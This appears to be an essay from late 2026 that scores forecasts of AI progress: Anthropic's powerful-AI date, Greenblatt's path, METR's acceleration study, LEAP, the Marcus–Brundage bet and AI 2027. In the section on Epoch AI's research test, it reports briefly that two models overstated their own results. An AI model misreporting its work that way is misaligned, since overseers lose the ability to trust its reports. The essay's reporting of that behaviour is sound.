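Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI is the most useful of those still open, because the company described what it expected in detail. It is less clear how confident the company was. In a web post of March 2025, Anthropic wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" and attributed this to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. But in the essay, Amodei wrote only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and that it might take much longer. Anthropic also used "could" in the document it sent to the government, although it added that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration".

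Redwood Research compared these versions, and Greenblatt interpreted the forecast as giving a probability of about 50%, though "could" might mean as little as 25%. He interpreted "early 2027" as the first third of the year, or charitably the first half, so his test allows until July. In November 2025 he put his own probability for the forecast at around 6%.

Greenblatt's main reason came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The trend pointed to a horizon of about 16 hours at a 50% success rate by the end of 2026, far short of what automating AI research would require. Greenblatt also thought METR's tasks were easier than real work inside AI companies. He expected the last few human skills to be hard to automate, and thought one to four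 years might pass between automating a company's engineering and reaching powerful AI.

The counterargument he was most sympathetic to relied less on trends. Eighteen months earlier, AI could hardly do any programming on its own, but it had since become decent at many kinds. Another 18 months of similar progress might be enough to automate engineering, particularly if companies began training models directly on longer tasks. He agreed that the time-horizon trend was too new to rely on heavily, but still thought powerful AI by early 2027 was unlikely, even if AI fully automated engineering by the end of 2026.

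### Greenblatt's month-by-month path

Greenblatt wanted to test Anthropic's forecast before July 2027, so he worked out what 2026 would look like if the forecast were right. He assumed steady progress and placed powerful AI in March 2027. He took the order of events from the *AI 2027* scenario and compressed the timeline to about 60% of its length, because Anthropic's date was six months earlier than the scenario's and actual progress was already about four months behind the scenario.

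Greenblatt reconstructed the path, but Anthropic made no such intermediate predictions. The path's task lengths are based on how long a typical engineer at the company would need with the right skills but no special knowledge of the task.

| Month | Speed of research engineers with AI | What AI can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times normal | Tasks of about 1.5 hours, half the time |
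| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Day-long tasks, usually |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two-week tasks, usually |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks of many months, usually |
| December 2026 | Far beyond 5 times | All or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | No longer relevant | All or nearly all AI research |
| March 2027 | No longer relevant | Everything in the definition of powerful AI |

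Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three to four times slower than on the path. He estimated that December 2026 would look roughly like the path's March 2026, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast as normal and AI doing tasks nearly a day long.

In the first half of 2026, time horizons followed the path much more closely than they followed his estimate. *Over eight months of progress in two* puts the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. Greenblatt halves METR's figures to estimate performance on a company's internal tasks, which gives six hours, close to the one workday that the path requires in March. For Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, *Over eight months of progress in two* gives 87 hours. Half of that is about a week's work, and the path that month is between a day and two weeks. The 87 hours is extrapolated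 from other benchmarks rather than measured, so it is weaker evidence than the 12 hours.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The best evidence on later months comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewing employees and examining internal data, including results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Progress on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

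*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's figures that AI alone made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. In November 2025 Greenblatt had estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. By that conversion, the speedup at Anthropic would imply engineers working ten times as fast, well beyond the path's figure for September. It is more likely that the conversion was too pessimistic, or that METR's estimate is too high, than that engineers had become that fast. In informal polls in October, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence.

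METR's estimate has weaknesses. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from every developer gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment, though METR took no payment and disclosed the redactions.

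Progress on AI autonomy at Anthropic is clearly behind the path. On that path, AI would be doing nearly all research engineering without people by December. METR learned that Anthropic's researchers use it mainly as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (full statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

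Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, points to one reason. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-made one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

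A second test, TasteVal from P-Zero Research, seems to show the opposite. It measures how well AI designs experiments and interprets results on eight tasks from real AI development. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the baseline set by 24 human experts at about a thirtieth of their cost per attempt. But the test supplies the research problem, and NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) notes that it doesn't measure the ability to choose one. The two results are consistent if AI is now very good at carrying out research on a given problem but still poor at coming up with new ideas.

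Greenblatt found a similar gap in his experiments in early 2026. His agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on large software projects whose results were easy to check. On a difficult AI research task, they did the equivalent of a few days to a little over a week of work, mostly because they were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

### Greenblatt's own forecasts

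Greenblatt's numerical forecasts for 2026 were too low. In August 2025 he noted that AI time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with a historical average of about 210 (Greenblatt, 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). But he predicted that they would double about every 170 days over the following two years and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. If the extrapolation for Mythos Preview is right, they reached two weeks in April 2026, more than a year and a half early.

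His figure of 16 hours for the end of 2026 also looks far too low. Early in 2026 the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*. At that rate, a horizon of 12 hours in February would reach about 80 hours by December. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

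Greenblatt admitted much of this in spring 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on large, easy-to-check programming tasks that need few new ideas as on METR's tasks. The actual ratio seemed to be around 20. He explained that on such tasks AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its work against them, so a mistake rarely ruins the result. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

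His 6% forecast for powerful AI by early 2027 may still score better than Anthropic's 50%. If AI fails all three of his tests in July 2027, he will lose 0.09 bits and Anthropic will lose one. If powerful AI arrives in time, he will lose about four bits and Anthropic will again lose one. His errors about 2026 would remain even if he scored better on this question, and they don't make Anthropic's date right.

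Powerful AI by July 2027 remains unlikely, because AI still can't do AI research without people and the deadline is only seven months away. But 6% now seems too low. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz, who thinks some people are overreacting to METR's findings, gives a little under a 50% chance that AI could replace all of a company's human AI researchers in 2027, which is a less demanding milestone (*Quickly, There's No Time*). Both forecasts extend six months past the deadline in Greenblatt's test.

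### What Anthropic says now

Anthropic's leaders no longer repeat their 2025 forecast with the same confidence. Jack Clark, another co-founder, still held roughly that view in September 2025. In 2026 he put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research at about 30% by the end of 2027 and more than 60% by the end of 2028. Powerful AI should be able to do nearly all AI research, so he could hardly have thought it more likely than not to arrive by early 2027. In October he shortened his timeline, writing that full recursive self-improvement was now more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. That still allows many months more than the original forecast.

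A reader of Greenblatt's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* guessed that the forecast was a "slightly stale 'company line'" that Anthropic would either update or quietly drop. Clark's statements fit that guess fairly well, though Anthropic's warnings have become more urgent as its date has become less certain. In June 2026 the company warned that recursive self-improvement might be closer than many people believed, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. METR also thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

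Anthropic's own policy may now affect whether its forecast comes true. On September 12 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and he thought a coordinated slowdown could give companies one or two more years before models reach a critical level (Minval Politika's *Маск забил тревогу из-за ИИ*). If the industry does slow down and powerful AI arrives in 2028, the forecast will still have failed, because Anthropic attached no condition to it. But the miss would be poor evidence that Anthropic had misjudged the technology, so the record should mention the slowdown.

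Clark, Altman, Greenblatt and Lifland's group all publicly revised their forecasts in 2026 to predict faster progress. Such a revision is easier to announce than a missed date. Greenblatt was the most open of them, since he also published a list of what he had got wrong.

### The sceptics' record

Marcus's best-known forecast for 2025 was correct, because no single system solved more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. He added that he "wouldn't be shocked" if AI reliably solved none of them, but that statement is too weak to score. For 2026 he predicted that domestic humanoid robots would be "all demo and very little product". This forecast looks correct too, since the roboticist Rodney Brooks told him in September 2026 that no deployed humanoid robot was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. However, Brooks is a fellow sceptic and was judging productivity, not sales.

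Marcus and Brundage agreed on the bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on December 30, 2024. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. To expect to break even, Brundage had to think he had about a 91% chance of winning, while Marcus had to think he had only about a 9% chance. The bet is therefore much stronger evidence of Brundage's confidence than of Marcus's.

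A panel of judges will decide, and the terms are fairly generous to AI. A task counts if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried. Ten completely separate systems would not qualify, but some tailoring to each task is allowed. The evidence in early December 2026 is uneven:

| Task | Evidence | Provisional verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an unseen film, including when to laugh | Depends on a test by the judges | Uncertain |
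| Answer searching questions about a new novel | Taylor thought AI could perhaps do this by the end of 2025 | Probably met |
| Write newspaper-quality obituaries without invented facts | Marcus still listed invented facts as a weakness in September 2026 | Uncertain |
| Master almost any new video game within hours | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, but its games are simple | Close |
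| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | The same weakness, though invented cases are easy to check for | Uncertain |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Greenblatt's agents completed large projects, with bugs and missing features | Not met in spring 2026 |
| Write Pulitzer-level books | No accepted example | Not met |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays | No accepted example | Not met |
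| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-level discoveries | Major results in mathematics, but no new paradigm | Not met, open to dispute |
| Turn written proofs into machine-checkable form | AI now does this for research mathematics, but the agreed test requires success on 20 papers out of 20 | Probably met |

In September 2026 Marcus put the number of solved tasks at "approximately zero", which seems too strict given the results on games and proofs. Marcus is still the favourite to win. He and Brundage classed four tasks as suitable for ordinary adults, two for experts and four for the most capable people. Even if AI does all of the first six, Brundage needs at least two of the last four. Converting proofs could be one, but he would also need a great book, a great screenplay or a great discovery, and the judges would have to agree that it was great.

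In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave Gary Marcus an 83% chance of winning his bet with Miles Brundage (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). If he wins, their forecast will have scored about 3.2 bits better than Brundage's break-even probability. Both men agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of AGI, but failure wouldn't rule it out. For example, AI could automate most office work and still be unable to write an Oscar-level screenplay.

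Other sceptical forecasts are either easier to get right or too distant to check. In 2025 the writer Daniel Jeffries predicted that AI would not be doing "any job a human can do" within one or two years. He is right so far, but he would be right even if AI could do every job except one. The same year, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that AGI was about a decade away, and Andrew Ng, also an AI researcher, put it decades away or longer. AGI in 2027 would be strong evidence against both estimates, but if it hasn't arrived by then, we will still have little evidence about which estimate is better.

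## How experts, superforecasters and scenario writers did on measurable milestones

Nobody will know for years whether Karpathy's estimate of a decade until AGI was better than Ng's estimate of several decades, but forecasts of narrower milestones can already be scored. If someone predicts that the best AI will score 40% on a particular mathematics test by the end of 2025, a scorer only has to look up the result. AI companies' revenue and METR's time horizons are also published, so forecasts of them can be checked the same way. Hundreds of people can forecast the same number, so their accuracy can be compared in a way that Musk's and Amodei's can't.

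These questions still need careful criteria. OSWorld tests AI on simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Hundreds of people had forecast the score for 2025, but a major update that July changed most of the tasks. Results can also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored about 25% on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI got 18.7%.

Milestones also leave out much of what people want to know about AGI. RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, has seven self-contained problems with quick feedback, whereas a real AI project may involve millions of lines of code. A high score therefore doesn't mean AI can automate research. Revenue shows customers find AI worth paying for, but not which tasks it can do on its own.

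### Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The institute published its first accuracy results on September 2, 2025, when 38 of the questions had known outcomes.

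Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
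| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts beat the superforecasters by about six bits on the log score over the four questions. That would favour the experts by roughly 65 to 1 if the questions were independent. But all four depended on how fast language models would improve, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four.

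Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. This was partly because superforecasters expected less change than experts, which made them more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million tonnes a year and experts 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

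The institute found that individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

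The tournament also gives little help in deciding whom to trust about the distant future, because the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. One question due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will lose 6.6 bits and the experts 3.5.

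### Forecasts for 2025 from people who expected fast progress

AI Digest ran the survey about 2025 in which Planned Obsolescence registered forecasts. The organisers recruited most of the 421 participants through X and a newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, about 17 years earlier than the median in the 2023 survey of researchers. Three-quarters of participants thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

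Participants forecast seven quantities for the end of 2025, and could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
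| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

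The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because of luck. Around the time the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the highest known score on the test from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

On Cybench, some participants didn't extend the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. The SWE-Bench forecasts were too high, though the reasoning behind them still seems sound. Companies worked hard to improve their scores, and benchmark scores often rise quickly once models can do about half the tasks. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, but no single model solved that many.

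Revenue was the largest underestimate. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the three companies' revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, even though they also expected AI to transform the world within 15 years. Tripling from the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew nearly fivefold.

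On average, the participants' ranges contained the outcome about 77% of the time, close to the ideal 80% and far better than the ranges Carlini's readers chose. Only a third to two-fifths of participants gave valid ranges, and these were probably the more careful ones. Most of this group had allowed for revenue as high as the actual figure, so they were less surprised than the $16 billion median suggests.

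The organisers also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk rating in four areas. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework, so nobody could resolve that question. The average Brier score for the other three was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, but participants clearly underestimated how much AI could help beginners make weapons.

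People who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted the benchmark scores about equally well. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, are an example. So a good record of predicting benchmarks is weak evidence that a forecaster's AGI date is right.

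### The LEAP panel and forecasts of time horizons

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel, known as LEAP, to collect precise forecasts from people with more standing in the field. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, whom the institute chose from industry, academia and elsewhere. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The panel is due to run for three years.

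In its eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the increase that the panel expected by December had come within three weeks of the survey's start.

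Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview before the survey closed, so some panellists could have known that a much stronger model was coming. They may have doubted that its time horizon would be so long, or extended the trend in METR's published results. Few were probably certain of their median, and the 3.1-hour figure for May does not show that their ranges were wrong.

The panel also estimated when AI would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037. In 2022 the experts had expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters, but on this question the superforecasters expected it sooner. Superforecasters had also revised their views more over the previous nine months, as one would hope given that they had previously underestimated AI progress. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will affect society by 2040, their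 average forecast rose by 0.39, compared with 0.20 for experts.

Several of LEAP's questions have no public number to settle them, so LEAP resolves them by the panel's own later opinion. For the AGI question, experts estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100. The median expert gave 80%, with a median date of 2050 if it happens. Forecasters answering such a question are predicting other people's judgments, which is easy to confuse with predicting the event. One such confusion appears in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Readers objected to how the institute had framed one of these questions, and it revised both the report and the announcement.

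People also dispute how much a long time horizon means in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam examined figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. By his reading, AI reached 80% success only on tasks that take a person up to about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows generously for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates on METR's scale for comparable models were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

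Part of the gap arises because the measures count different people's time. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. Even after adjusting for the full tenfold difference, METR's horizons would still be three or four times too long for work inside an AI company. Naam is right that a forecast of 3.4 hours is a poor guide to a researcher's actual workday. But the LEAP panellists were forecasting METR's measurement, and their forecast was too low.

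### Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and a member of the LEAP panel, scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and experts somewhat less. He found that those who had been too optimistic were mainly company leaders, and only slightly.

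He included himself among those who were too slow. In March 2025 he had published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, with a list of what the current trend implied for the end of 2026. He now thinks about three items on that list were on track and three or four too slow. He made more formal forecasts for LEAP, in some haste, from August 2025:

| Question | Todd's forecast | Result by October 2026 | Todd's assessment |
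|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% in September 2026 | Far too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 | Far too low |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9 | Above 3 hours since spring | On track |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 | Within his range |
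| Revenue of the leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July | Within his range, perhaps too high |

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether it would stay fast or return to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between the two. He also thought about test scores in the wrong way. When progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the score.

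Todd's choice of questions favours his conclusion. Two of his five forecasts are about tests of mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest, and those two are the only clear misses. The timing also favours it, much like the timing effect Taggart and colleagues found with broken products. The best score on a test can only go up, so a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low at any time before then, but it can't prove too high until the deadline. Someone who scores such forecasts in October will find underestimates and very few overestimates. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion may turn out to be an overestimate, but he couldn't yet count it as one.

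Some forecasts from roughly the same period were too high. The AI Digest participants overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified and public concern about technology. In May 2025, an Epoch AI researcher wrote that scores on FrontierMath would clearly pass 50% that year and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast, but they reached 40.7%. Todd accepts that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

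Todd's count of hits and misses also depends on the width of the ranges. LEAP often asks for 25th and 75th percentiles, and the outcome should fall outside that range half the time. If Todd's ranges were of this kind, a well-calibrated forecaster should expect about two misses in five. At least two of his three hits are provisional, because their deadlines fall at the end of 2026. The size of the misses is better evidence than their number. A forecaster who thought 32% was the most likely FrontierMath score for December would have given little weight to 94% in September.

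The claim that "almost everyone" underestimated progress is right about revenue and about mathematics in 2026, but too strong for the other milestones. Revenue forecasts were too low across groups. The AI Digest participants' median forecast was about half the true figure. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that about five months early.

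### Mathematics, from 2054 to 2026

The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI's AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

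In August and September 2025, LEAP asked a similar question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The forecast missed by a wide margin, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the panellists' reasons, which is rare for forecasts that miss by so much.

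Those with low forecasts had a good base rate to rely on, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. They thought success at the Mathematical Olympiad meant little, because its problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. Some believed that language models would need a different design before they could be creative. One expert quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, as saying in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from anything serious on these problems.

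Panellists with high forecasts pointed to the trend on mathematics benchmarks and noted that proofs are easy to check, which makes mathematics easier for AI to practise. Many also cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Forecasters later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. A different company solved it first, about two months later than Hassabis had suggested. Some panellists had dismissed his remark as corporate talk, although it was the best evidence they had.

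A few of the low forecasts may reflect the Clay Institute's prize rules rather than the panellists' views of AI. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it makes an award, so a solution published in 2026 cannot win before 2028. Panellists who thought the question required an official award had good reason to give 2027 almost no chance.

Todd put the probability at 7% by December 2027, and now calls that estimate "woefully off". He had not expected AI to improve so quickly on FrontierMath, and he thought there might be a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Underestimating progress on FrontierMath was a widespread mistake. In October 2025, when models had solved 57% of its problems at least once, Epoch AI's *AI in math* judged that less than 70% were within reach of existing models. Eleven months later, a single model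 scored 94%.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast for a Millennium-level problem | How it scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (survey median) | December 2024 | About 2054 | Wait about 17 times too long |
| LEAP experts (median) | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027 | 3.3 bits lost |
| Todd | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 | 3.8 bits lost |

Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would produce a solution during 2025. That forecast counts as false, but it lost only 1.3 bits and was off by less than a year, while the survey median was off by 28 years. The questions differ, so this doesn't prove that McLau is the better forecaster.

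Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the wave of results, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd, who doesn't quote Schmidt's wording or give a probability, so Schmidt can be credited only for the direction of his forecast. Marcus's reply is easier to judge because he all but ruled the forecast out. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the machine-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

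Marcus did better in his bet with Brundage, where he named particular tasks and a deadline. His mistake here resembles that of the panellists with low forecasts. Research does differ from exam problems, but those panellists expected AI to take decades to progress from one to the other, and in mathematics it took about a year. Naam's figures suggest that the gap between tests and practice is still wide in AI companies' everyday work, where answers are harder to check.

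### *AI 2027* against events

A scenario is harder to score than a survey answer because its writers describe one path through many linked events. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI fully automates programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo published the first grading on the project's blog on February 12, 2026, and put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that the leading AI company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and reached $500 billion around October, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the predicted speed.

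The scenario's accuracy varied widely between items. It predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It forecast revenue of $18 billion for the leading company at the end of 2025, slightly below OpenAI's actual figure of about $20 billion. Progress on time horizons was at 66% of the pace shown in the project's original chart, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace its model actually implied. The original chart is the better standard because it is the one readers saw.

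The AI Futures Project also went through the text sentence by sentence. AI agents appeared in mid-2025 and struggled to find wide use, as the scenario described. The leading American companies were closer together than it described, up to two months apart instead of three to nine. The graders admitted that a long passage on how companies train models was already true at publication, so it was a description rather than a forecast. One reader gave only a B or B-minus to a sentence about models being "frequently updated", because the writers had not defined "frequently".

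In August 2026 the project raised its estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Revenue was now well ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. By Todd's count, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But in August the project also stopped grading older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where the scenario had expected faster progress than occurred. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the change in which predictions were graded.

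The scenario's writers had assumed that AI was already speeding up software research noticeably in early 2025, but they later decided that the effect had been much smaller. Their estimate for late 2025 roughly matched their original estimate for the start of the year, so progress on this prediction looked far behind schedule even though the effect had grown. One of the graders wrote in a reply to readers that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

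The clearest misses were about politics and public opinion. The writers expected the Chinese government to have merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority by mid-2026, but there was no sign that it had. They also expected OpenBrain to be secure against criminal gangs and dishonest staff, a standard they don't think Anthropic or OpenAI meets. Their largest numerical error was on public concern about AI, which had barely moved in the poll they chose. They suspect the poll is a poor measure, since people plainly talk about AI more than they used to. They may be right, but the original measure should stay in the record.

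Forecasters rarely publish this much about their own errors, and most of the underlying numbers are public. But the people who wrote the scenario also decided which predictions to keep and how to combine them. Someone with no stake could redo the calculation from the published spreadsheet. The range of 20 percentage points suggests how much the answer would depend on such choices.

The writers built the scenario around the single most likely path, which was faster than their median estimates, so a pace below 100% also doesn't mean they were too confident. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms human programmers was 2030, three years after the date in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would be able to replace a leading company's programmers by mid-2027.

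### Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He used AGI to mean models that could do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, rated three of his predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade.

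Aschenbrenner was most accurate on investment. He predicted that spending would climb towards a trillion dollars, and companies have spent even faster than he projected. In an earlier audit, Nathan Delisle found that Aschenbrenner's estimate of growth in AI computing power, including gains from better algorithms, had also roughly held up.

The third "on track" is more doubtful. Aschenbrenner predicted that models would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026, so the prediction is now due for a verdict. The grader relied mainly on benchmarks, including a score of about 83% on a test of knowledge work, but in the Berkeley researchers' test on real assignments, agents completed only about one in four. Newer models would do better, but a benchmark score alone isn't enough to judge a claim about work.

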